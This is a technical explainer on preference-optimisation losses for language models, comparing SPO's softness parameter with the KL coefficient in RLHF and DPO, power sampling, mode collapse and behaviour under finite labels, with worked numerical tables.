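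In *TMPO*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train image generators to match the softmax of scaled rewards, which they describe as the maximum-entropy distribution for a given expected reward. Their method generates a group of images for one prompt and adjusts the model so that the images' relative probabilities match the softmax of their rewards. Because the method compares images only within the group, the normalising constant over all possible images cancels, much as it does between two answers in SPO.

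### Reward scale and labeller noise

The softness parameter is measured in units of reward, so its value is hard to interpret without knowing what one unit of reward represents. In the Bradley-Terry model, a reward difference of one unit between two responses is a difference of one in the log-odds that labellers prefer the higher-reward response. The scale of the rewards therefore depends on how consistently the labellers choose.

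Suppose that r now stands for how good an answer seems to labellers on some scale of its own, and that their judgement has noise of scale τ, so that

P(y1 beats y2) = σ((r1 − r2)/τ).

With label noise τ, the Bradley-Terry model assigns scores of r/τ. Training divides these by the softness α, so the policy tends to the softmax of r/(τα). The end point therefore depends on label noise and softness only through their product.

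In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which varies τ in simulated labellers, labellers who pick the better of two answers 90 per cent of the time at τ = 1 pick it 75 per cent of the time at τ = 2. A policy trained with α = 0.5 squares the labellers' odds, so it favours the better answer by 81 to 1 with the τ = 1 labels and by 9 to 1 with the τ = 2 labels. Reaching 81 to 1 with the τ = 2 labels would require α = 0.25.

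So the same α gives a sharper policy when labels are more consistent. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) treats 1/τ as an annotator's level of commitment, with 1 for the ideal annotator and 0 for one who labels at random. A developer who pays for more careful annotation would end up with a less varied policy, even if the prompts, answers and α stayed the same. A value of α that works well on one dataset may therefore make the policy too sharp or too soft on another.

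Comparisons can identify only the reward gap divided by the noise scale, so more comparisons would not separate τ from the scale of r. The same problem arises in all logistic models. *Quantifying Theory in Politics* (2023) shows that changing the scale of the logistic noise has the same effect on the data as rescaling the coefficients, which is why researchers usually fix the noise scale by convention.

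Ratios between noise scales are easier to recover than their absolute values. *Nested logit* (2026) analyses models that let the scale vary between groups of options. In these models, researchers must fix exactly one scale and can estimate the others relative to it. Similarly, if two teams of labellers shared the same values of r, their choices would show that one team was, say, twice as noisy as the other, but not how noisy either was in absolute terms.

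Economists can sometimes choose a more meaningful unit. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (2026) explains that when people choose between products with different prices, one can fix the coefficient on cost at −1 and estimate the scale instead, so that the other coefficients become amounts of money. Ordinary comparisons of chatbot answers include no price, so this method can't set a unit for their rewards.

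The trained policy depends only on r/τ, which we can estimate from the data, so we can predict the policy without knowing τ itself. If the noise varies from prompt to prompt, a single α produces a sharper policy on the prompts that labellers find easy to judge.

Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagree 37 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, and that researchers think much of this is random error. If two independent raters disagreed that often about a pair of answers, each would choose the more popular one about three quarters of the time. Between those two answers, a policy with α = 1 would also choose the less popular one about a quarter of the time, reproducing any rater errors. A smaller α would make the policy choose the more popular answer more often, bringing it closer to a majority vote.

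### Whole answers and single tokens

Raising a trained policy's probabilities to a power seems to be a way to change α without retraining. If the policy is the softmax of r/α, then raising the probability of every answer to the power k and renormalising gives the softmax of kr/α, which is the policy that training with α/k would have produced. For example, squaring and renormalising the probabilities of a policy trained at α = 1 gives the policy for α = 0.5.

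Changing the sampling temperature, a setting in most language-model software, resembles changing the softness parameter but generally has a different effect. At temperature t, the model raises its next-token probabilities to the power 1/t, renormalises them, draws a token and repeats. This generally gives a different distribution over answers than raising the probabilities of whole answers to the power 1/t.

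For example, suppose a model trained with α = 1 has three possible two-token answers to a question. The first token is "Not" with probability 0.4 and "Probably" with probability 0.6. "Not" is always followed by "sure", and "Probably" is followed by "yes" or "no" with equal probability.

| Answer | Policy at α = 1 | Retrained at α = 0.5 | Sampled at temperature 0.5 | Retrained at α = 2 | Sampled at temperature 2 |
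|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not sure | 40% | 47% | 31% | 37% | 45% |
| Probably yes | 30% | 26% | 35% | 32% | 28% |
| Probably no | 30% | 26% | 35% | 32% | 28% |

"Not sure" is the most likely of the three answers to begin with. Halving α makes it more likely, as it should, but halving the token-level temperature makes it the least likely. Doubling α and doubling the token-level temperature also move its probability in opposite directions. Slocum and colleagues note that sequence-level temperature, unlike token-level temperature, always preserves the ranking of whole answers.

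The difference comes from when the renormalising happens, as *Power-SMC* (2026) explains. Squaring the first-token probabilities gives 0.16 for "Not" and 0.36 for "Probably". The two continuations of "Probably" each have probability 0.5, so their squares add up to 0.5. The sequence-level calculation keeps this factor, which gives "Probably" a total weight of 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.18, barely more than the 0.16 for "Not". Sampling token by token renormalises the two continuations to add up to 1, so "Probably" keeps its full weight of 0.36.

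In general, the correct weight for a next token is its own probability raised to the power k, times a look-ahead factor, which is the sum, over all possible continuations, of each continuation's probability raised to the power k. Sampling temperature leaves this factor out. The two methods agree when the factor is the same for every candidate token, as it always is for the last token of an answer, because nothing follows it. Temperature is therefore an exact substitute for α when the answer is a single multiple-choice letter. A policy trained at α = 0.5 and sampled at temperature 2 would give each letter the same probability as one trained at α = 1.

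Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, give an exact formula for the disagreement. For two candidate tokens a and b, the sequence-level odds of a over b equal the token-level odds multiplied by

exp((1 − k)(H_a − H_b)).

Here H_a and H_b are the Rényi entropies of order k of what follows each token. Rényi entropy is another measure of spread and, like ordinary entropy, equals log m for an even choice among m options. In the example, with k = 2, the entropy is log 2 after "Probably" and zero after "Not", so the formula halves the odds of "Probably" over "Not", from 2.25 to 1.125. Compared with temperature, sharpening whole answers therefore favours tokens whose continuations are less spread out. Powers below 1, which correspond to a larger α, have the opposite effect.

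A rule that uses only the next-token probabilities cannot supply the missing factor, because two tokens with the same probability may lead to very different continuations. Calculating the factor exactly would require summing over every possible way of finishing the answer.

### Sampling from powers of a language model

Several groups have tried to approximate the calculation since 2025, mostly to improve models' reasoning without further training. Their papers usually use α for the power, so a larger α means a sharper distribution. In the notation here, a power of k = 4 corresponds to dividing α by four.

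*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proved that low-temperature sampling does not produce the power distribution and proposed a sampler for it. The sampler starts with a draft, picks a random position and has the model rewrite everything from there. It then accepts or rejects the new version based on how probable each version is under the power distribution and how likely the rewriting step was to turn each into the other. The unknown normalising constant cancels in this comparison. With enough repetitions, the drafts follow the power distribution, but long texts can require an enormous number of repetitions. Power-SMC instead extends many candidate answers in parallel and periodically drops those with low weights and duplicates those with high ones.

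Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that such samplers do not reach their target with a realistic amount of computation. In one run of Power-SMC with 64 candidates and k = 4, the effective number of candidates fell to about 8 within 64 tokens, and the final candidates came from only 6 distinct beginnings. The samples also hardly changed when they varied k, which makes k a poor substitute for α, since it is supposed to control how sharp the distribution is. They conclude that the samplers work mainly as a search for high-probability answers.

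The alternative is to train the model towards the power distribution. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues did this with k = 4, training on the model's own answers, weighted by their probability under a frozen copy of the original model. They then estimated how much the model had sharpened by comparing its next-token probabilities with the original's. The estimated exponent ranged from 1.19 to 2.02, depending on a second term in the loss that keeps the model near ordinary low-temperature sampling. The estimate is indirect, because even a perfect power distribution has no single exponent at the token level, but it suggests that the trained model was considerably softer than its nominal target.

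Talwar and colleagues also trained models towards the power distribution. One of these, Qwen2.5-7B, had no instruction training and collapsed into very short answers. Each additional token multiplies an answer's probability by a number no greater than 1, so short answers tend to have higher probabilities, and raising these to a power increases their advantage. This result bears on whether powers could replace α even with a perfect sampler.

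Raising a policy's probabilities to a power is equivalent to using a smaller α only if those probabilities are already the softmax of scaled rewards. In a real language model, they also reflect an answer's length, how common its wording is, and other effects of earlier training. Raising them to a power amplifies all of these effects along with the labellers' preferences, while changing α in the preference loss changes only how strongly the policy should respond to those preferences.

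## How does the softness parameter differ from the KL coefficient in RLHF and DPO?

The softness parameter α sets only how concentrated the policy is. RLHF and DPO instead use a KL coefficient, β, which also sets how strongly the reference model influences which answers the policy favours. The two parameters have the same effect if the reference model gives every answer the same probability, but the distributions of real language models are far from uniform.

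### The best policy under a KL penalty

In RLHF, the policy is trained to maximise the average reward minus β times its divergence from the reference model. We can find the optimum as we did for the entropy bonus, by moving a tiny amount of probability from y2 to y1. Per unit of probability moved, the average reward rises by r1 − r2 and the divergence rises by log(π1/π2) − log(ref1/ref2), where ref1 and ref2 are the reference model's probabilities for the two answers. At the optimum, the gain equals β times the cost:

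r1 − r2 = β [log(π1/π2) − log(ref1/ref2)].

Only one policy satisfies this for every pair:

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The policy's odds between two answers therefore equal the reference model's odds multiplied by the labellers' odds raised to the power 1/β. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrangian and describes it as an exponential tilt of the original policy.

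Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret KL-penalised training as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. In ordinary Bayesian inference, however, enough data outweighs the prior. Here, more comparisons make the estimated rewards more accurate but don't reduce the reference model's weight.

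Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 10, 30 and 60 per cent, the reverse of the labellers' order. The values of exp(r) for A, B and C are still 6, 3 and 1.

| β | A | B | C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.90 |
| 2 | 18% | 38% | 44% | 1.04 |
| 1 | 29% | 43% | 29% | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 52% | 39% | 9% | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 0.3% | almost 0 | 0.02 |

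Changing β can change the ranking of answers, whereas changing α never does. The most likely answer in this table is C at β = 2, B at β = 1 and A at β = 0.5. Entropy doesn't always rise with β. Here it peaks near β = 1 and then falls, because a large β pulls the policy back towards a lopsided reference model. *MGE-PO* (2026), which analyses the choice of a single next token, makes the same point about its KL weight.

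When answers have equal rewards, the softmax of r/α gives them equal probability, but a KL penalty keeps their relative odds the same as in the reference model, however small β becomes.

### Why β has two effects

The KL penalty combines two terms, as both Slocum and colleagues and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) point out:

−KL(π‖π_ref) = entropy of π + average of log π_ref(y) when y comes from π.

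The first term rewards variety, and the second rewards answers that the reference model finds likely. Multiplying both by β and adding the reward gives an entropy-regularised problem with an adjusted reward, r + β log π_ref. Its solution is the softmax of

(r + β log π_ref) / β.

The β in the numerator sets how much weight the reference model's log-probability has in an answer's score, while the β in the denominator is a softness parameter, like α.

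Researchers describe β in two ways, each accurate but covering only one of its two effects. Rafailov and colleagues say it controls how far the policy deviates from the reference model. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) calls the same constant in the DPO loss the "preference temperature".

As a result, sharpening a policy and lowering β are different operations. Squaring the policy for β = 1 in the table and renormalising keeps B the most likely answer, with 53 per cent, whereas lowering β to 0.5 puts A first, with 52 per cent. To get the policy for β = 0.5 from the one for β = 1 without retraining, we have to square the policy, divide by the reference model's probabilities and renormalise. More generally, the policy for β/k is proportional to π^k × π_ref^(1−k), where π is the policy for β. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*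 (2025) uses a token-level version of this relation to estimate the effect of slightly larger or smaller values of β, and adjusts β separately for each preference pair during training.

### From the optimum to the DPO loss

DPO uses the formula for the optimum in reverse. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(y) = β log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z.

We can't compute Z, because it is a sum over every possible text. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z cancels from this. Rafailov and colleagues substitute the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and fit the policy to the labellers' choices by maximum likelihood. The loss is

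L_DPO(π) = −E log σ(β log [π(w)/π_ref(w)] − β log [π(l)/π_ref(l)]),

where w is the winner and l the loser. As with SPO, this is a logistic regression. The prediction of the labellers' log-odds is β times the change in the policy's log-odds since training began, whereas in SPO it is α times the policy's log-odds themselves.

SPO and DPO therefore start training with different predictions. The policy usually begins as a copy of the reference model, so DPO initially predicts even odds for every pair. In the example, SPO with α = 1 predicts that labellers prefer C to A by 6 to 1, because the policy produces C six times as often. The labellers actually prefer A by 6 to 1, so SPO's initial push on this pair, p − q, is 0.71, compared with 0.36 for DPO with β = 1.

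As with SPO, and under the same conditions, DPO's loss is smallest when every prediction matches the labellers' probability, which happens only when the policy is π_ref exp(r/β)/Z. DPO and RLHF therefore ideally reach the same policy, provided that RLHF's reward model has learned the correct rewards.

### DPO with a uniform reference model

If π_ref gives every answer the same probability, it cancels from the DPO loss, leaving

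L_DPO(π) = −E log σ(β log [π(w)/π(l)]).

SPO's preference loss is −(1/α) E log σ(α log [π(w)/π(l)]). With β = α, the DPO loss is α times this loss, so both lead to the softmax of r/α. Their gradients also differ by a factor of α, which affects the choice of learning rate.

With any other reference model and β = α, DPO's end point is SPO's end point multiplied by the reference probabilities and renormalised. In the example with β = 1, multiplying 60/30/10 by 10/30/60 gives a ratio of 6:9:6, or about 29/43/29 per cent.

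Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, reached the same loss while training machine-translation models. DPO has to store and run a reference model alongside the policy, and they used a uniform reference to avoid this. They justify their method, CPO, as an approximation of DPO by proving that DPO's loss plus a constant is never larger than the loss with a uniform reference. The proof assumes that DPO's reference model already matches the preferred translations perfectly.

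This bound is a weak reason to expect similar policies. Because probabilities can't exceed 1, it holds for any reference model, including ones that lead DPO to very different policies. It is also loose. If the reference model gives a typical losing answer a probability of e^(−100) and β = 0.1, the constant is −10, while the DPO loss starts at 0.69.

CPO also adds a term, −log π(w), which raises the probability of the winning translations and can greatly change the trained policy. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers and 80 per cent of labellers prefer the first. With β = 0.1, the preference term alone would make the policy about a million times as likely to give the first answer as the second. With the likelihood term added at equal weight, the policy gives the first answer only about 83 per cent of the time.

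*Soft Preference Optimization* describes CPO as concurrent work and presents its own preference loss as the right one to minimise, however much computation that takes. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) gives another justification for the α = 1 case. It shows that minimising the SPO loss with α = 1 is equivalent to minimising the average KL divergence, over pairs of answers, between the labellers' preference probabilities and the policy's.

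### Does DPO drift to determinism?

*Soft Preference Optimization* claims that SPO is better than DPO and RLHF at avoiding deterministic policies. It argues that developers with a very large preference dataset don't need regularisation. If they reduce β to nearly zero, DPO gives a single answer to each prompt, while SPO without its KL term still gives the softmax of r/α.

This compares DPO at a β near zero with SPO at an α that is not near zero. If both parameters go to zero, both policies become deterministic, and with a uniform reference they do so in the same way. DPO with β = 1 is no more deterministic than SPO with α = 1.

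The preprint also cites an argument by Azar and colleagues that DPO can become deterministic. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) explains that this argument concerns the regularisation DPO loses by not training a separate reward model. The argument matters most when data are limited, and SPO's preference loss has no separate reward model either.

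The advantage of SPO is that we can weaken the reference model's influence without sharpening the policy. In DPO, the only way to give the labellers' preferences more weight relative to the reference model is to lower β. In the example, β has to fall to about 0.42 before A reaches 60 per cent, and the policy is then 60/35/5, which gives C half the probability it would have under preference matching. No value of β gives 60/30/10 with this reference model, but SPO's preference loss does at α = 1.

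### Which penalty gives the softmax exactly?

Reward maximisation can also reach this softmax, but only with the right penalty. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) write the penalty as a term R(π(y)) added to the reward of each answer y, where π(y) is the answer's probability. They work out which functions R make the reward-maximising policy equal the softmax of r for any rewards, so that it matches the labellers' preferences exactly.

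At the optimum, moving a little probability between answers can't help, so r + R(π) + πR′(π) must be the same for every answer. If the policy is the softmax of r, then r = log π plus a constant. Substituting this gives

R(π) + πR′(π) = −log π + constant.

The left-hand side is the derivative of πR(π). Integrating and dividing by π gives

R(π) = −log π + C1 + C2/π.

The two constants have no effect on the optimum. C1 adds the same amount to the score of every policy. The average of C2/π is C2 times the number of answers, which is also the same for every policy. The only part that matters is −log π, whose average is the entropy. Preference matching therefore requires an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1. (The proof that nothing else works needs at least three possible answers. With two, each probability determines the other, and other functions also work.)

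The KL penalty corresponds to R = −β log π + β log π_ref(y). It fails the test if β is not 1 or if log π_ref(y) varies between answers. Xiao and colleagues conclude that standard RLHF does not match preferences, even with a perfect reward model, unless β = 1 and the reference model is uniform. Replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence doesn't help, because the reference model still affects the result.

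Repeating the calculation with the softmax of r/α as the target gives R = −α log π plus the same kinds of constants, so within this family of objectives, only an entropy bonus of weight α reaches SPO's end point. The theorem doesn't apply to SPO's preference loss, which fits probabilities to the labellers' choices instead of maximising an average reward.

Xiao and colleagues want exact matching only for prompts where the answer depends on opinion or taste, not for those with a single correct answer. They also found that a pure entropy bonus could produce unnatural text, which is a reason to keep some influence from the reference model.

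### Splitting the KL penalty

Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but give its influence a separate weight. Their method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), maximises

average reward + α × entropy + β × average of log π_ref(y).

The last term is minus β times the cross-entropy between the policy and the reference model. The problem is again an entropy-regularised one with the adjusted reward r + β log π_ref, but the softness is now α, so the optimum is

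π(y) = π_ref(y)^(β/α) exp(r(y)/α) / Z.

(Some intermediate lines of their proof have the wrong sign on the reference term, but the final formula is correct.)

The same substitution as in DPO gives a loss that needs no reward model:

L_SPL(π) = −E log σ(α log [π(w)/π(l)] − β log [π_ref(w)/π_ref(l)]).

SPL reduces to DPO when β = α and to α times SPO's preference loss when β = 0. The table uses the earlier reference model (10/30/60) to show the effect of lowering β in DPO, and in SPL with α fixed at 1. Each cell gives the percentages for A, B and C.

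| β | DPO | SPL with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 / 43 / 29 | 29 / 43 / 29 |
| 0.5 | 52 / 39 / 9 | 44 / 38 / 18 |
| 0.1 | 99.7 / 0.3 / 0.0 | 57 / 32 / 11 |
| Approaching 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 60 / 30 / 10 |

In SPL, lowering β moves the policy towards the labellers' preferences without making it deterministic. If we instead hold β fixed and change α, the ratio α/β acts as a sequence-level temperature on the DPO policy.

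Setting α = 1 has been described as giving proportional representation of people's preferences, apart from the influence of the reference model. That influence can be large even when β is small. Suppose that 80 per cent of labellers prefer one long answer to another, but the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability e^50 times lower. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the reference model divides the odds of choosing the preferred answer by e^5, or about 148. The odds fall from 4 to 1 to about 4 to 148, so between the two answers the policy chooses the preferred one less than 3 per cent of the time.

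Large gaps like this are plausible. Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of responses and compared the probabilities that their Llama-2-7B reference model assigned to them. The model often assigned nearly all of a pair's combined probability to one response, while the reward model's preferences on the same pairs were much more even. Xiao and colleagues suspect that differences in response length are partly responsible.

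Other methods have separated the two weights for different reasons. In *One Goal, Many Challenges*, Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025) propose a loss for preference data with known biases, such as a bias towards long answers. The loss has a weight γ on the policy's log-odds, a separate weight β on the reference model's log-odds, and extra terms to counteract each bias. Without those terms, it is the SPL loss with γ in place of α.

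### Where SPO's full loss ends

In practice, SPO also uses a reference model, because its full loss adds KL(π‖π_ref) to the preference loss. The algorithm in *Soft Preference Optimization* gives this KL term a weight of 1. The full loss no longer leads to the softmax of r/α, and in general it doesn't lead to the RLHF or SPL policy either.

We can see this with two answers. Let p be the share of labellers who prefer the first, π the policy's probability for it, z the policy's log-odds and z_ref the reference model's log-odds. The preference loss pushes z up with strength p − σ(αz), and a KL term of weight λ pushes back with strength λπ(1 − π)(z − z_ref). Training stops when

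p − σ(αz) = λπ(1 − π)(z − z_ref).

Suppose that p = 0.8, α = 1, λ = 1 and the reference model is even. Then σ(z) = π and z_ref = 0, so the equation becomes

0.8 − π = π(1 − π) log [π/(1 − π)].

The solution is π ≈ 0.655, where both sides of the equation are about 0.145, so the policy gives the preferred answer 65.5 per cent of the time, not 80 per cent. DPO with β = 1 and the same even reference model gives exactly 80 per cent, so in this case SPO's full algorithm matches preferences less closely than DPO.

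When α is small, the preference loss makes the policy lopsided, and the factor π(1 − π) then makes the KL term weak. With α = 0.1 and everything else the same, the preference loss alone leads to odds of 1,048,576 to 1, and adding the KL term changes these odds by less than 0.1 per cent. This doesn't happen in RLHF, because the factor multiplies the gradients of both the reward and the KL penalty, and so cancels.

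The full loss can also have more than one minimum, so the guarantee of a single minimum in SPO's Theorem 1 doesn't extend to the loss that SPO minimises in practice. Suppose that α = 0.1 and λ = 1 as before, but the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of only 1 per cent. The loss then has one minimum where the policy gives that answer about 14 per cent, and another where the policy favours it by about a million to one. Training that starts from the reference model reaches the 14 per cent minimum. DPO with β = 0.1 and the same reference model would favour the preferred answer by about 10,600 to 1.

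With three or more answers, the final policy also depends on how often each pair appears in the dataset. Common pairs contribute more to the gradient of the preference loss, while the KL term does not depend on the dataset.

The KL term helps set the probabilities of answers that labellers never compare, which the preference loss does not determine. For example, if the reference model gives answers A, B and C equal probability and labellers compare only A and B, then with α = 1 and a KL weight of 1, the full loss has a single minimum at about 40% for A, 26% for B and 34% for C. When several answers are never compared, the policy keeps the reference model's odds among them.

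SPO estimates the KL term by sampling answers from the policy and summing the divergences between the two models' next-token distributions. By the chain rule for KL divergence, which *MGE-PO* sets out, this sum equals the KL term on average if the answers come from the current policy. SPO reuses each batch of answers for many steps to save computation, so the estimate is approximate, and the result of training may differ somewhat from these calculations.

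The preprint includes the term partly for empirical reasons. It compares several regularisers by training Llama2-7B with each and measuring how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the result to the model before preference training. The win rate was 60.8 per cent with the KL term over the policy's own outputs, 59.9 per cent with a KL estimate that used only answers in the dataset, and 54.1 per cent with CPO's likelihood term. The choice between a KL penalty and a likelihood term therefore seems to have mattered much more than where the answers came from.

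### Do KL penalties lead to a single answer by design?

Mode collapse means that a model gives nearly all its probability to one or a few outputs. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that under common settings the optimum is collapsed, so a better optimiser wouldn't help. These settings include a small β and equal rewards, as when a checker gives every correct solution the same score. If the reference model makes one correct solution nine times as likely as another, the optimum keeps that ratio at every β. Their proposed remedy, MARA, changes the target distribution so that it has several modes.

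*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that if the reference model gives every option some probability, the KL-regularised optimum does too, and concludes that collapse is impossible. This is compatible with the result above, because the paper counts a policy as collapsed only if an option's probability falls to zero. A policy that gives one of two answers a probability of one in a million has not collapsed by that standard, but it almost always gives the other answer.

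The order of the two distributions in the penalty also matters less than one might expect. RLHF uses KL(π‖π_ref), the "reverse" divergence, and the "forward" divergence KL(π_ref‖π) has a reputation for preserving variety. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) argues that neither prevents a model from losing problem-solving strategies when it trains on automatically checked answers. The optimum under the forward penalty is

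π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (c − r(y)),

where c is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With an 80/20 preference, an even reference model and β = 0.1, this gives the preferred answer 96.5 per cent, while the reverse penalty gives it 99.9999 per cent. At β = 0.01 the forward penalty gives it 99.6 per cent. It therefore preserves much more variety at a given β, but still leads to a single answer as β goes to zero.

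Collapse can also be worse than the formula predicts if the model can't represent the ideal policy. With rewards of 0 for invalid outputs and 1 for valid ones, a small β should lead roughly to the reference model restricted to valid outputs, which may be quite varied. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this with bigram models, which choose each symbol based only on the previous one. At β = 0.02, the trained models gave valid outputs 99.6 per cent of the time, but their average entropy was only 0.23. Their total variation distance from the target, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for those with no overlap, averaged 0.70. Other bigram models achieved 0.36, so much closer policies were available. Results were similar for all eight random starting models. These are toy models, but they show that the tabular assumption can hide a large loss of variety.

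*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the average-reward objective and argues that the KL penalty only counteracts it. Without a penalty, even a small difference in reward keeps increasing the odds of the better outcome for as long as training continues. The paper instead divides each reward by the outcome's current probability, which leads to probabilities proportional to the rewards. A KL penalty is then needed only to keep the policy near the reference model.

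The optimal RLHF policy becomes nearly deterministic because the usual values of β are small compared with typical differences in Bradley-Terry reward. The KL penalty does not always cause this collapse, since with β = 1 and a reference model that gives both responses equal probability, RLHF turns an 80/20 preference into an 80/20 policy. Developers can raise β to avoid collapse, but this also brings the policy closer to the reference model. In SPL or SPO's preference loss, they can raise α alone.

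## Does the softness parameter still set the end point when data are finite?

The proof that training ends at the softmax of r/α requires each pair's recorded win rate to match the labellers' true probability. Most preference datasets contain only one label per pair, so each recorded win rate is 0 or 1. With such a label, making the winner more likely relative to the loser always lowers the loss, so the loss never reaches a minimum at any α.

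Write Δ for the policy's log-odds of the winner over the loser, log[π(w)/π(l)]. For one pair with one label, SPO's preference loss is −(1/α) log σ(αΔ), which slopes downwards at every value of Δ. If Δ is a free number that starts at zero and follows this slope, it grows at a rate of

dΔ/dt = 1/(1 + exp(αΔ)).

Integrating gives

Δ + (exp(αΔ) − 1)/α = t,

where t is training time, meaning the learning rate times the number of steps.

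| Training time t | Δ with α = 1 | Δ with α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 45.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 115 |

At t = 1,000 the policy's odds are about 1,000 to 1 with α = 1 and about 7 × 10^19 to 1 with α = 0.1. Neither policy has reached an end point. Δ grows at the same rate in both at first, and later roughly as log(αt)/α, so α controls how fast the policy sharpens, but how sharp it gets depends on when training stops.

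A few extra labels often don't fix this. If two thirds of labellers prefer A, three independent labels all agree a third of the time. With more than two answers, the loss has no minimum at finite logits whenever the answers can be split into two groups where one won every comparison against the other. Raising all of the winning group's logits together then keeps lowering the loss. A prompt with two answers and one label always splits this way.

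SPO's full loss also has a KL term, which can stop the growth at some values of α but not others. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability and the KL term has a weight of 1. With α = 1, training on a single label raises the winner's probability to 78 per cent. With α = 0.1, the growth never stops, because the preference loss pushes Δ up more strongly than the KL term pulls it down, at every Δ. Going from an even split to certainty then lowers the preference loss by 6.9 and raises the KL term by only 0.69.

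### IPO and soft labels

Azar and colleagues made the same objection to DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2023). In DPO, Δ is the change in the policy's log-odds since training began. If a share p of labellers prefer the winner, the optimum is Δ = log[p/(1 − p)]/β. As p approaches 1, this grows without limit, however large β is. The KL coefficient β is meant to keep the policy near the reference model, but it has almost no effect when preferences are nearly certain. Every preference looks certain when each pair has only one label.

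Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), maximises the average probability of winning a comparison, minus the KL penalty, instead of the average reward. A probability can't exceed 1, so the gain from sharpening the policy is limited. The loss on one comparison is

(Δ − 1/(2β))².

A single label now leads to Δ = 1/(2β), which is 5 when β = 0.1. If labellers disagree, the end point is Δ = (2p − 1)/(2β).

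IPO therefore has a finite end point, but it isn't the softmax of scaled rewards. Its log-odds depend on the difference in win probability, while DPO's depend on the difference in reward. With a reference model that gives both responses equal probability, IPO reproduces an 80/20 preference at β ≈ 0.22 and a 99/1 preference at β ≈ 0.11, so no single β matches both.

Another remedy is to record how strongly labellers prefer an answer. If seven out of ten people choose A, its soft label is 0.7. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), Furuta, Lee and colleagues obtained such labels from the language model PaLM 2-L. They prompted it to pick the better of two answers, compared the probabilities it gave to "(1)" and "(2)", and averaged the results over both orders of the answers.

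One of their baselines, conservative DPO (cDPO), weights the loss for each outcome by its soft label. If the label is p̂ and the policy predicts q, the update is proportional to p̂ − q, so training stops at q = p̂, as it would with unlimited labels. The same change to SPO's loss would restore the softmax of r/α, provided that the soft labels are accurate and the comparisons connect all the answers. A small α magnifies errors in the labels. If the rater gives 0.95 where people would split 80/20, the policy's odds at α = 1 are 19 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, which is 4.75 times too high. At α = 0.1, they are nearly six million times too high.

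GDPO, the paper's new method, has no such stopping point. It multiplies Δ by 2p̂ − 1 inside the logistic function, so near-ties raise Δ less strongly, but Δ keeps growing for any label above 0.5. GDPO still scored better than cDPO. On a dataset of everyday plans, the rater preferred the trained model's answer to GPT-4's 72 per cent of the time for GDPO, 66 per cent for DPO and 36 per cent for cDPO.

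Furuta and colleagues attribute cDPO's weak result to a mismatch between modelling preferences and generating text. Their evaluation favours sharp policies because they sampled at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most likely next token, so a policy gains nothing from getting the other probabilities right. The rater, like the model that supplied the labels, was an instruction-tuned PaLM 2-L. When they measured how well each policy predicted preference labels, which is closer to what SPO's theorem is about, cDPO had the best average accuracy.

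### β also changes the size of the training steps

If stopping time matters, so does anything that changes the speed of training, and in DPO β does. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, separates two roles of β. It sets how large a change in log-odds the loss treats as strong evidence of a preference, which depends on how noisy the labels are. It also multiplies the gradient, which is

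−βσ(−βΔ).

SPO's loss has a factor of 1/α in front, which removes this multiplier. For DPO, the right-hand side of the equation for Δ becomes βt instead of t. At t = 1,000, the two losses give these values of Δ for a single label:

| α or β | SPO's preference loss | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 0.1 | 45.7 | 21.8 |
| 0.01 | 218 | 4.9 |
| 0.001 | 443 | 0.5 |

With SPO's loss, a smaller α always moves the policy further in a given time. With DPO, lowering β also moves the policy further up to a point, but if β is too small, the gradient is so weak that the policy hardly moves.

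Kruzhilov found this pattern in a real model. The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for six epochs on HelpSteer3, which has about 36,000 training pairs. It used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes steps proportional to the gradient, with the same learning rate for every β. The table gives some of the results, measured at the epoch with the lowest validation loss. The divergence is from the reference model, and Δ is averaged over held-out pairs.

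| β | KL divergence per token | Average Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 12 |

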